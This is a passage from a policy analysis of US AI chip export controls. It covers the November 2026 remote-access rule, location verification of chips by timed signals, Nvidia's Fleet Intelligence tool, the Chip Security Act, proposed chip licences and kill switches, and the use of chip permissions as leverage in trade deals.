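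The checks may then expand to include customers' workloads. Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) tells companies to ask who ultimately benefits from the computing and whether an intermediary is training models for a restricted company. Katten suggests that providers have customers state their uses, ban resale to restricted companies, and reserve the right to audit customers and cut them off. A recommender system must be "exclusively used" for recommending, and a provider can hardly confirm that without some idea of what the chips are doing. An audit clause written to prove ownership could therefore give the provider access to a customer's work.

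Much of this is avoidable. The data centre could keep the ownership documents and give the seller a signed statement that no restricted company has access above the threshold, with a description of how it checked. The seller would then know the check had been done without receiving a list of names. The rule requires "sufficient information", which might allow this. If BIS confirmed that it does, sellers would have no incentive to collect more. BIS could also exempt customers too small to matter and set a deadline for deleting the records.

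### Ownership as a stand-in for conduct

The rule uses the location of a company's owner to predict what the company might do. The best argument for this is that a provider can check ownership before the customer runs anything, whereas conduct is hard to observe, even with detailed chip readings. China's 2017 intelligence law could also override a company's good intentions. On this view, the main concern is who could make the company hand over its model, which depends on where the company and its parent are.

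The prediction is still crude and can be wrong in both directions. The Chinese-owned start-up would need a licence for its 800 chips even if it made software for scheduling deliveries. Under this control, a German company with no restricted owners or customers could rent ten times as many chips to train a model that helps people write malware. Egan and Heim's scheme would have been more likely to flag the German company than the start-up.

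Whether that is a flaw depends on what the rule is for. Ownership is a relevant test if the aim is to keep computing power from a rival state, and the main objection is then that the rule also burdens companies with no connection to the military. It is a poor test for finding dangerous AI projects. BIS justifies the rule by the first aim but lists harms, such as disinformation, that companies from any country could cause. The recommender exception shows that BIS can also write a rule based on use when it is confident that the use is harmless.

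A cautious provider may make the prediction even cruder by turning away a customer with a Chinese director. This is quicker than tracing the shareholders, and the provider has little to lose if the customer is small. But the rule doesn't depend on citizenship or ethnicity, and a company in Penang with no parent elsewhere isn't restricted just because a Chinese citizen owns and runs it. The rule is only weeks old, so no one yet knows how often providers do this. To find out, BIS would have to ask them whom they refused as well as whom they served. The rule also gives a refused customer no obvious way to show that the provider got its ownership wrong.

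## Find out who could track chips or switch them off

Identity checks can establish who is buying chips but not where the chips will be a year later. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, describes the usual smuggling route in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A distributor or shell company in Malaysia or another third country imports the chips legally, someone relabels them and ships them to China, and the shell company disappears. The article cites a Financial Times investigation that found $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips reached China in three months through Southeast Asian ports.

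Officials could respond with location verification, which checks that a chip is in the country where it is allowed to be, or with remote shut-off. Someone who can locate a chip can't necessarily shut it off, and different people may hold these two powers. Public arguments often treat the two as the same.

### How a timed signal locates a chip

GPS is a poor way to locate AI chips, because its signals are too weak to reach the inside of a data centre and are easy to fake. Most proposals time messages over the internet instead. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, describe how this would work:

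1. A server in a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a challenge, such as a new random number.
2. The chip signs the challenge with a private key that is unique to it, and sends it back.
3. The landmark checks the signature, which shows which chip replied, and measures how long the reply took.
4. The landmark turns that time into a distance.

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 km a second, or 200 km a millisecond. The signal has to go there and back, so

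greatest possible distance = speed × time ÷ 2

A reply that takes 1 millisecond therefore means the chip is within about 100 km, if the signal travels by fibre. The chip is usually closer, because cables don't run straight and network equipment adds delays. A cautious official could use the speed of light in a vacuum instead, which raises the limit to 150 km. A fast reply is good evidence that a chip is nearby, but a slow reply proves little, because congestion can also delay replies from nearby chips.

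Even a crude check can be useful. Suppose there is a landmark in Kuala Lumpur, near the Malaysian provider. The Chinese island of Hainan is more than 1,800 km away, so a reply within 12 milliseconds rules out China, even if the signal travels at the speed of light in a vacuum. Myanmar, which is also under a US arms embargo, is about 800 km away, so ruling it out takes a reply within about 5 milliseconds. Chips close to a forbidden border are harder to place. Using several landmarks helps, because the chip must be where all their circles overlap. O'Gara and colleagues suggest satellite links where officials need more accuracy.

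None of this is very expensive. According to Transformer, IAPS estimates that a worldwide system would need 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. Research from the same institute suggests that updating the chips' built-in software might cost less than $1 million.

### What the check reveals and what it misses

The landmark operator learns which chip replied, roughly where it was, and that it was switched on and connected. The reply contains none of the customer's code, data or conversations, and it doesn't show who owns or rents the chip. If the Chinese-owned start-up's engineers log in from Shenzhen, the check will still correctly place its 800 chips in Malaysia. Location verification can help against smuggling, but not against the renting that the November rule restricts.

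It also can't find chips that are in storage, broken, or in a data centre kept off the internet for security, because they don't reply. Somebody has to decide how to treat these chips. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that when measurements can't rule out a restricted location, regulators could assume the worst. This would catch more smuggling, but it would also put chips with ordinary faults under suspicion. If 1% of the Malaysian provider's 4,000 chips failed to reply on a given day, the regulator would have 40 suspect chips even if nobody had smuggled any.

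A monthly check would show little except that the chips are still in the country, but a check every few minutes would show when the large US developer brought its 2,000 chips into use and when they went offline. Anyone who pooled the results from all countries would have a map of other countries' AI computing, including their governments' own. To avoid most of this, the landmark operator could check rarely, tell the regulator only whether it has ruled out that the chips are in a forbidden country, and then delete the recorded times.

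### Nvidia's tool becomes compulsory for some

Nvidia already has a tool that does something similar. TRT World, a Turkish broadcaster, described it shortly before its release as optional software that customers would install themselves. It estimates a chip's location from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers. Nvidia said it was meant to help data-centre operators monitor the health and inventory of their chips. The company expected to start with its Blackwell chips and was looking for ways to support older models, such as the H100 generation.

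Nvidia announced the tool, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025. The company confirmed to Reuters that the tool could show which country a chip was in but wouldn't say whether it could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes a report by MIT Technology Review.

On 30 November, Nvidia announced a requirement for some neoclouds outside the United States that will let the Commerce Department audit which chips they have and where. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips and that Nvidia will also check customers' sites after delivery.

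So within a year, a maintenance tool that customers could refuse became a condition for some of them. This is function creep, although preventing smuggling is a reasonable purpose. The Malaysian provider is the sort of customer Nvidia had in mind, and it should ask exactly which readings leave the building. Fleet Intelligence also collects data on how the chips perform, which in enough detail can show what sort of model a customer is training. A location check needs only the signed reply and the time it took. If Nvidia sent the Commerce Department only those, the audits would expose much less about the provider's customers.

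The provider should also ask what happens if the tool fails or the provider refuses to install it. Like any seller, Nvidia can stop supplying a customer, but its announcement doesn't describe a way to disable chips it has already sold.

### The Chip Security Act in December 2026

The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would replace Nvidia's voluntary policy with a legal requirement. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version by 42 votes to 0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025). By November the Senate's version of the annual defence bill included the Act, but the Trump administration had not endorsed it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). It had changed little by early December, Eastland reported, and Congress expected to release the final text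 within days. Congress has passed the defence bill every year for half a century, so the Act will probably become law.

The details below come from the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Representative Bill Huizenga offered in June. The final wording may differ. The amendment would give Commerce a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for AI chips sent abroad. The mechanism could be any of these:

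- regular audits or inventories at the customer's site
- regular signed statements from an American or other trusted company that all the chips are accounted for
- timed signals to a trusted landmark
- another method that Commerce finds reliable

Commerce could require different mechanisms in different regions and from different companies. That makes sense if the risk of smuggling varies, but it would also let officials burden a country for reasons unrelated to smuggling. Rehman (2026), who has no legal training, points out in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that inspections would be only one of several options, and argues that the text should call for inspections at short notice or at random instead of "periodic" ones.

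The register may be the most intrusive part. Commerce could record the location and current end-user of every exported chip, and could require designers, sellers, distributors and the firms that guard the chips to supply the information. The register would combine the results of identity and location checks. Rehman wants it to be compulsory because it could later help to verify a treaty. That is a fair reason, but the June text sets no date for deleting entries and doesn't limit their use to smuggling cases.

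The bill has become milder in other ways. The original, the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025), allowed 180 days instead of a year. It would have required exporters to report credible information that a chip had been diverted, while under the June text Commerce only "may" include a duty to report failed checks. The 2025 bill also told Commerce to study how to verify workloads and how to modify illicitly acquired chips, which would include slowing or disabling them. The June text removed both topics but still lets Commerce study any method it thinks appropriate for preventing unauthorised use.

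The June text also says that nothing in it directs Commerce to require a mechanism that hinders a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing stops a chip from working outside a permitted area. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says the draft bill prohibits features that could disable a chip without due process. The June wording is weaker, because it limits only what the Act orders, and another clause preserves Commerce's other enforcement powers. A real ban would have to bar Commerce from requiring shut-off under any law.

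### "Potentially infeasible"

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, objected that the bill's tracking requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who co-sponsors the bill and has designed chips himself, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said to him in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this." They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm his account, as Newsroom America notes.

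There is firmer evidence than Foster's recollection. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, quotes Nvidia as calling software location checks "technically feasible to develop" and points to working prototypes on H100s. Nvidia has since built such a tool and required some customers to run it, so it's hard to argue that the basic method is infeasible.

Location verification may still prove unreliable across millions of chips and against determined smugglers. O'Gara and colleagues list open questions about accuracy near restricted countries, false alarms and the cost of serving so many chips. In July 2025 the trade associations asked for a feasibility review before any law. The campaigners answered that nobody can prove a system at global scale before deploying it. The June text would partly satisfy both sides by requiring the Commerce Department to report on feasibility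 and cost within 210 days and propose rules within 270.

Nvidia also said in an October statement that the known diversion of controlled American products was insignificant compared with the capacity China already has, according to the Argentine news site Infobae. The Financial Times figure suggests otherwise, though nobody has a reliable count of smuggled chips. Without one, it will be difficult to show that tracking has worked.

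### How a chip licence works

An official can use tracking to learn that a chip is in Shenzhen, but not to disable it or slow it down. A chip licence would let him do that, because a chip without a valid licence runs slowly or not at all. This licence is separate from the export licence that lets a seller ship the chip. O'Gara and colleagues describe a design by James Petrie, a compute security researcher, in which the licence has four parts.

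| Part of the licence | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| The issuer's signature | The owner writing a permission of his own |
| The ID number of one chip | Using the same permission on many chips |
| A serial number that rises with each licence | Using an old permission again |
| A usage limit | Running the chip for ever on one permission |

The issuer signs each licence with a private key. The chip holds the matching public key in memory that nobody can alter, and can use that key to check a signature but not to create one. If the signature, ID and serial number are valid, the chip runs and a meter counts its work. When the count reaches the limit, the chip shuts down or slows until the owner supplies another licence.

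The issuer sets how many operations a licence covers, and the chip's speed determines how long it lasts. An H100 does about 2.6 × 10^21 operations in 30 days at full speed, so a licence for that many would last 100 days at 30% of full speed. With a short licence, the issuer can stop a smuggled chip quickly, but an honest owner has to renew often. The Malaysian provider would need 4,000 licences at each renewal.

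A kill switch stops a chip only if the chip receives a command to stop, so a chip that never gets the command keeps running. A chip that needs a licence instead stops unless someone gives it permission to continue. Licences are therefore better at stopping smuggled chips, which may never go online, but they are much more dangerous when the issuer makes a mistake.

Companies already sell products with parts of this design. Many personal computers check the signature on their built-in software before they start, and Intel has sold chips with functions that customers unlock by buying a licence. But nobody has built a tamper-resistant version for governing AI. Ansari describes a design by Petrie that spreads small security blocks across the chip, each of which checks licences and controls some essential circuitry. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors each would use about 0.5% of an H100's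 transistors. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip metering, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. Nobody could add such blocks to the 4,000 H100s that the Malaysian provider already owns.

### Foster's plan to add licences

In 2025 Foster told Reuters that he would propose rules to track chips and to stop chips without a proper licence from starting up. The Chip Security Act would show where chips are but would not let anyone disable them, according to MIT Technology Review, as reported by Infobae. Foster says he will propose a stricter bill in 2027 that would require each advanced chip to verify its licence before going online.

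Location verification doesn't lead automatically to shut-off, but at least one of the Act's sponsors wants Congress to take both steps. To add shut-off, Congress would have to pass another law and chip designers would have to build new parts. Opponents of licences therefore have time to object, and they can do so without opposing tracking. Supporters of tracking could try to reassure them by backing an explicit ban on shut-off in the Act.

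| Measure | What its controller learns | Can its controller stop a chip? | Who would control it | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fleet Intelligence | Which chips a provider has, roughly where, and how they are performing | Nvidia has announced no such power | Nvidia, with audits by Commerce | Compulsory for some foreign AI cloud providers |
| Chip Security Act | Whether chips have been diverted, and possibly who uses each one | No | Commerce, mostly through companies | Attached to the defence bill, not yet law |
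| Chip licences | Which chips their owners still want to run | Yes, by not renewing | Whoever holds the signing key | Foster plans a bill for 2027 |
| Kill switch | Depends on the design | Yes, by sending a command | Whoever can send the command | Not part of the Act |

The strongest argument for licences is that they would deter theft and smuggling, because a stolen chip that will soon stop working is worth little. Officials also wouldn't need to trace stolen chips across borders. O'Gara and colleagues suggest requiring licences only for exports to countries with a high risk of theft or smuggling, or if future AI systems become dangerous enough. But every chip owner in those countries would depend on the issuer all the time, even though licences would help only when someone diverted a chip.

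### The Clipper chip

The United States has tried to put a government key into commercial hardware before. In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, which the National Security Agency had designed to encrypt telephone calls. Each chip had its own key, and the government kept a copy in two halves, one at an agency of the Commerce Department and the other at the Treasury. Police with legal authority for a wiretap could get both halves and listen.

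Manufacturers didn't have to use the chip, but the government hoped that its own purchases would make Clipper the standard. Privacy groups and technology companies opposed it, and many argued that foreigners would never buy a telephone that the American government could listen to. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found a flaw that let users keep the encryption without giving the police usable access. Few people bought Clipper phones, and the government had abandoned the scheme by 1996.

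Clipper is a good precedent for the problem of trust, because splitting the key between two agencies didn't reassure people who distrusted the government that ran both. It also showed that outside researchers can find a serious flaw in a design that government experts had approved. That is a reason to publish the design of any chip licence before selling chips that depend on it.

The Clipper case is a weaker guide to whether a licence scheme would fail. Customers could easily ignore Clipper because it was voluntary and they had other ways to encrypt a call. Someone who needs the best AI chips has few alternatives to Nvidia, so a licence scheme could survive even if most customers objected. The Clipper keys also let the government listen to calls, whereas the key for a chip licence lets the key's holder stop the chip owner's work but reveals nothing about it.

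### China asks Nvidia about backdoors

In 2025, China's main cybersecurity regulator similarly asked Nvidia whether features such as location checks could serve as backdoors, hidden ways for the United States to get into secure systems. Transformer reports that Nvidia denied this in a statement, saying that its chips contained no "kill switches" or encrypted backdoors and that both were bad ideas.

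The regulator was partly confusing location checks with kill switches and backdoors. Checking a chip's location with a timed signal requires neither, and the Chip Security Act doesn't ask for them. According to security specialists cited by TRT World, companies could verify a chip's location without harming its security or the customer's confidentiality. The Chinese government also wants its companies to rely less on foreign chips, so it had something to gain from raising doubts about them.

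But the suspicion had some basis. By then Foster had publicly proposed stopping unlicensed chips from starting up, and the Senate bill directed Commerce to study ways of modifying chips that had been diverted. A foreign customer also can't easily confirm that a complicated chip has no hidden functions. Nvidia could help by letting outside experts, including foreign ones, inspect the software that answers location checks. Its promises are still harder to rely on because the US government can change the law.

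### What could go wrong with a switch

The greatest danger is that officials will switch off chips for political reasons. This is easy to hide when chips need a renewed licence to keep running, because an official can shut down a critic's chips by delaying the renewal, without giving an order that a court might review. The owner then has to prove that the delay was deliberate while the chips sit idle.

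Licences are also a clumsy way to punish one customer. If the issuer refuses to renew the licences for the Chinese-owned start-up's 800 chips, the provider can move the start-up to some of the 1,136 chips that nobody is renting. To be sure of stopping it, the issuer would have to withhold licences for the whole data centre, which would also cut off the university group and the US developer.

**A thief who stole the signing key** could sign licences for smuggled chips if the design requires them, and the control would fail without anyone noticing. If chips can be shut off remotely, the thief could disable them in many countries at once. Recovery would be hard either way. Petrie's licence design keeps the issuer's public key in memory that nobody can alter, so that owners can't replace it with their own. Unless the designers had included a spare key, the issuer couldn't replace it either, and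 every chip already sold would go on accepting the thief's signature. Dividing the signing key among several parties makes it harder to steal.

Mistakes could also cause a mass outage, without any theft. Suppose every chip needs a new licence every 30 days, and the issuer's systems break down for two days. If the renewal dates are spread evenly, about 267 of the Malaysian provider's 4,000 chips will stop. If they all fall on the same day, all 4,000 could stop, along with the chips of every other provider on the same schedule. A grace period of a few weeks, in which chips run at full or reduced speed without a new licence, would prevent most of this. It would also let smuggled chips work for a few more weeks, which seems a small drawback.

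Foreign customers may also stop trusting American chips. Transformer reports a worry that compulsory tracking would drive foreign governments to competitors such as China's Huawei. Huawei's chips were still far behind Nvidia's in 2025, but the risk grows as they improve. Nvidia made its tool compulsory only days ago, so there is no good evidence yet of how many customers would leave because of tracking alone. Foreign customers have much better reason to refuse a chip that Washington could switch off than one that occasionally proves which country it is in.

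### Would tracking lead to looser export rules?

Supporters say tracking could help foreign customers too. If American officials were confident that chips stay where they are sent, they could allow more exports with less paperwork. According to the U.S. Senate's 2025 bill, detecting smuggling would allow "increased flexibility in export controls" and larger shipments to more partners. O'Gara and colleagues are more cautious. They expect governments to need extremely high confidence before rolling back controls on countries they regard as adversaries, but think tracking could at least spare other countries from new controls.

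This is plausible. An official who can't tell which Malaysian buyers are smugglers has to restrict all Malaysian buyers to stop smuggling. Tracking could let the official restrict only the smugglers, and it would give honest companies an easy way to show that they still have their chips.

So far, however, the US has been adding export controls alongside tracking. The November rule imposed its licence requirement on Malaysia and four other countries about two weeks before Nvidia made its tool compulsory. In ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand*, Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy at the White House under President Biden, describes this part of the rule as a measure against smuggling. Tracking was supposed to make such controls unnecessary. Congress is also about to pass the Chip Security Act alongside the AI Overwatch Act, which Eastland says aims to block sales of chips as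 powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months.

The timing doesn't refute the claim, because officials have had little experience of tracking and may yet relax the licence requirement for countries where it works. But nothing obliges them to. The June text only asks Commerce to include in its report any recommendations for more flexible exports of chips with security mechanisms. Tracking also doesn't solve the problem of renting, so BIS would still have a reason to restrict Malaysian data centres even if no chip ever left the country.

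Congress could write both sides of the bargain into law. For example, it could exempt a Malaysian buyer from the new export licence requirement if the buyer's chips had passed every location check for a year and it rented out less than the permitted amount to restricted companies. Without such a clause, the buyer would give up information now, hoping that Commerce will be generous later.

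## Ask what else a government could use chip permission for

Malaysian buyers depend on the goodwill of American officials because those officials have so much discretion. The Commerce Department can allow or block exports of advanced chips without consulting Congress, according to the Reuters explainer in The Standard, so it can also attach conditions to a sale. Some conditions, such as a ban on reselling the chips to China, serve the purpose of the export control. A buyer or seller who badly wants the sale may also agree to conditions that don't, such as a payment to the US government.

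### The AI Diffusion Rule

On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, his administration announced the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have rationed AI chips worldwide by putting countries into three groups.

| Group | Members | Access to advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Close allies | 18 countries and territories, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan | No limit |
| Middle group | Most of the world, including India, Israel, Poland and Malaysia | About 50,000 chips per country through 2027 |
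| Embargoed countries | About two dozen, including China, Russia and Iran | Practically none |

Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) gives the national cap as 790 million TPP, which is about 50,000 H100s. The Malaysian provider's 4,000 chips would have used 8% of Malaysia's allowance. Small orders didn't count toward the cap, but larger importers would have had to race each other for the quota.

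A government could double its cap by signing an agreement with the United States. A company could apply for a trusted status that let it buy up to 320,000 chips over two years that didn't count toward its country's cap. In return, it had to meet security standards and promise not to use the chips for human rights abuses such as mass surveillance. The law firm Hughes Hubbard & Reed told clients that they might also have to give up business ties with China.

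The White House (2025) said it wanted to stop hostile countries from using American chips for weapons, hacking and surveillance, and to keep the most advanced AI in the United States and allied countries. Most of the conditions fit those aims, but one fits less well. To get a higher cap, a government had to align its clean-energy policy with the United States, as well as its export controls and technology security. Data centres use a lot of electricity, but a country's energy policy has little to do with whether its companies smuggle chips.

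Countries in the middle group objected to the label as much as to the cap. The group included 17 of the 27 EU countries, according to the European Parliament (2025). Members of the Parliament complained that the rule divided the single market, since a company in Vienna would have faced a limit that its competitor in Munich would not. The European Commission's *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič* described the EU as "an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk."

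Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (2025) argues that the Biden administration's rule formalized the use of chips as leverage for "geopolitical and technological concessions", and that other nations might see it as coercion. But it expects the rule to have little effect on most countries, because few of them plan data centres large enough to reach its limits. Under the rule, a country could get more chips by making concessions. It is a fairly weak inference that the administration wanted those concessions for their own sake, since most of them would have made smuggling harder.

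The rule never had any practical effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. Officials said the rule would have stifled American innovation and harmed diplomatic relations, according to Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls* (2025). It was not formally repealed until the rule on remote access took effect on 19 November 2026, so for eighteen months foreign buyers depended on a promise not to enforce it.

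### Payments for selling to China

Nvidia designed the H20, a weakened chip, to comply with earlier limits on sales to China. On 9 April 2025 the US government told the company it would need a licence to sell the H20 there, and Nvidia (2025) reported a $4.5 billion charge for excess stock and purchase commitments. In July the White House approved new sales. Weeks later, Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to pay the government 15% of their revenue from chip sales to China in exchange for export licences, an arrangement that Egypt Independent calls "an unprecedented quid pro quo".

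The legal basis was weak. In late August, Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, said that officials had expressed an "expectation" of receiving 15% but had published no regulation requiring it (Fortune, 2025). Nvidia warned investors that such a request could lead to litigation (Capital Brief, 2025). The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and a compulsory share of export revenue looks a lot like one. It's unclear whether the government ever collected the money. Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s in the quarter to October 2025, so the government's share for that quarter would have been at most $7.5 million.

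The arrangement for the H200, a much more powerful chip, has a firmer legal basis. In December 2025, after meeting China's President Xi Jinping, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell it to approved Chinese customers. Mondaq's *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified, With Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes the two measures that followed in January. Under a BIS rule, officials now review licence applications case by case instead of presuming they will refuse them. A presidential proclamation also imposed a 25% tariff on advanced AI chips imported for customers outside the United States. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, but the chips must pass through the United States for testing before going to China, which lets the government tax them as imports.

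Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that, besides the tariff, Chinese customers must screen their users, and shipments to China and Macau can't exceed half the number sold to American customers for use in the United States. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, said that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Officials also seem to have thought that selling China an older chip could slow its efforts to replace American ones, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*.

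Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation in the quarter to 25 October 2026, and the tariff on those sales might have been as much as $600 million. The permission still stands, but on 17 November the company said it was no longer shipping the chips and gave no reason. About 600,000 H200s were then waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing hadn't let them in.

Critics infer that the government sold permissions it should have decided on security grounds. The inference is strong for the H20. If the chip was dangerous enough in April to need a licence, Nvidia's agreement to pay 15% did not make it any less dangerous in August. The inference is weaker for the H200, because companies that pay the tariff must still meet the security conditions. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had lobbied for months to sell to China, but that doesn't prove his influence decided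 the matter.

Even a lawful payment creates a conflict of interest. In the quarter when the licence requirement took effect, Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s before the requirement applied. At that rate, a 15% share would bring the government about $690 million a quarter, which would give officials a reason unrelated to security to approve sales. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent presented the H20 deal as a model for other companies that want to sell sensitive technology to China.

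### Chips in negotiations between governments

Bargaining over chips began before Trump's second term. G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, got licences for Nvidia chips under Biden only after months of talks. G42 sold its holdings in Chinese firms, removed Huawei's technology and took Microsoft on as a partner, according to the Carnegie Endowment. The first two concessions reduced the chance of China getting access to the chips. The third may have too, since Microsoft could supervise G42's security, but it also gave an American company a valuable partner.

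The Trump administration has linked chips to investment more directly. In March 2026, the Commerce Department said it was discussing how to formalize its approach to selling chips to Saudi Arabia and the UAE, and acknowledged that both countries had agreed to invest in the United States, according to CNA's *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule* reports that the buyers had to invest a dollar in American AI infrastructure for every dollar they spent on AI infrastructure at home. The link is well established, but the matching requirement is only reported, and it is unclear whether Washington would have refused the chips without the investment.

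A draft rule would have extended this approach to the rest of the world. According to the Reuters report carried by CNA, countries wanting 200,000 chips or more might have had to invest in American data centres *or* give security guarantees. Tom's Hardware describes both as required. Under the first version, a rich country could have invested instead of promising to keep the chips secure. The Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita's *Waszyngton znów zablokuje polskie AI?* (2026) concluded that export control was no longer just about security and had become a tough bargaining tool. That describes the draft fairly, but Commerce then withdrew it on 13 March 2026, and an official said that all discussions of it had been preliminary.

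Chips have also come up in talks with China. Reuters, in Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*, calls the H200 permission "a special licensing agreement negotiated by Washington and Beijing", but that description doesn't show that China gave anything in return.

Under the November rule, the government could also use trade to enforce chip controls, rather than chip controls to win trade concessions. Commerce says it may respond to countries that tolerate evasion with measures such as import restrictions, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). If the restrictions covered ordinary goods, Malaysian exporters with no connection to AI could suffer because a local data centre broke the rules.

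### Four questions about a permission system

An assessor can ask four questions about any system for approving chip sales:

1. **Is the purpose written down?** If it isn't, nobody can say that an official has strayed from it.
2. **Are the criteria published?** A buyer should be able to predict the answer before applying, and compare it with the answer a competitor got.
3. **Must officials explain a refusal?** US export regulations tell BIS to give its reasons for a planned refusal, as far as national security allows, and to let the applicant reply. That is little help to an applicant who never gets a decision.
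4. **Can money or an unrelated concession buy approval?** A condition is related if it makes it less likely that the chips will reach someone who shouldn't have them or be put to a forbidden use.

| Measure | Written purpose? | Published criteria? | Can money or an unrelated concession help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Rule | Yes | Yes | Not money, but possibly clean-energy policy |
| H20 sales | Not for the 15% | No | Yes, 15% of revenue |
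| H200 sales | Yes | Yes | Sellers must pay a tariff, but it doesn't replace the security conditions |
| Saudi and UAE deals | Only in general terms | No | Yes, investment in the United States |
| November 2026 rule | Yes | Mostly | Its terms don't offer this |

The fourth question is the most important, but it's hard to answer without the first two. Suppose an official tells the Malaysian provider that its licence would come through sooner if Malaysia bought more American aircraft. Under the Diffusion Rule, the provider could have cited a published cap and asked why it didn't apply. With only a private deal, it would have no published rule to cite, and the official could leave the application unanswered.

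Published rules let smugglers keep each order just under a limit. Officials may also need to refuse a buyer because of secret intelligence, but they can keep the evidence secret and still publish the grounds for refusal. Those grounds don't need to include whether the buyer's government has been helpful on trade.

### Buyers who look for other suppliers

A buyer who fears being cut off may look for another supplier, even one with worse products. In 1998 Congress put commercial satellites under ITAR, the export rules that also cover missiles, and foreign manufacturers responded by selling "ITAR-free" satellites without American parts. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an opinion article by a politician who voted for the 1998 law, warns that tighter chip controls could have the same result.

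The analogy depends on whether there is another supplier. In January 2025 Biden officials argued that China couldn't make enough AI chips for itself, let alone for export, and the Carnegie Endowment noted that Huawei didn't seem to have built any data centres abroad with its own advanced chips. Townhall reports that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. This suggests that China's chip shortage, the main source of American leverage, may be easing, though domestic shipments aren't evidence that buyers in Malaysia or Poland have switched.

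China is the clearest case of a customer looking elsewhere. It had seen Washington block a chip that Nvidia designed to meet Washington's own rules. The share of Nvidia's revenue from China and Hong Kong fell from 26% in 2021 to under 8% in the first nine months of 2025, according to Asianet Newsable's *Can Nvidia Really Reboot China Sales With Its H200 Export Pivot?* (2025). The export bans caused much of that fall, and Beijing would probably have favoured domestic chips anyway. Still, by November 2026 it was keeping out H200s that Washington was willing to let Nvidia sell, so permission to buy them had become much less useful to Washington in a negotiation.

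Washington has also made it riskier to switch. In May 2025 BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere "risks violating" American export rules, because Huawei had probably relied on American technology to make them, according to Mondaq (2025). If the Malaysian provider bought Ascend chips because it feared losing its American licence, it might break American law. Such a warning keeps customers for now, but it gives their governments another reason to want chips that the United States can't control.

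The United States currently loses little by refusing a sale. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports a forecast by the investment bank Jefferies that the November rule could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by between $44 billion and $62 billion next year. Kress replied that the rule wouldn't affect total revenue, because other customers were waiting for the chips. The loss would come later, if refused buyers paid someone else to build a replacement in the meantime.

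### The AI Overwatch Act

Senators Jim Banks (Republican) and Elizabeth Warren (Democrat) sponsor the AI Overwatch Act, which would have Congress review changes to export rules. That could make it harder for future administrations to relax controls on China, according to The Standard. Banks got the Act into the Senate's defence bill in July 2026, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). The White House added provisions on Chinese use of overseas data centres, but by mid-November the administration had endorsed neither this bill nor the Chip Security Act, according to The Korea Times.

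Congressional review would probably have helped with the H20 and H200, because officials would have had to defend the payments before the sales went ahead. The Act's temporary ban on selling Blackwell-class chips to China would also make it harder for a president to offer them in trade talks. But he would lose a bargaining tool that might get something useful from Beijing.

Congress is also open to pressure. Eastland reports that in 2025 Nvidia led a campaign, with White House support, that got an earlier Banks proposal, the Gain AI Act, removed from the defence bill. The act would have let American companies buy AI chips before Chinese ones could, so it too would have used export control partly to favour domestic industry.

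The Act would do much less for a Malaysian or Polish buyer, because it mainly concerns sales to China and other countries that Washington distrusts. For buyers in friendly countries, the greater risk is an unexplained refusal or a demand unrelated to security. To protect them, Congress could require Commerce to report how many licences it refused or left undecided for each country, and what the United States received in connection with those it approved.

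## Compare the burden on large and small companies

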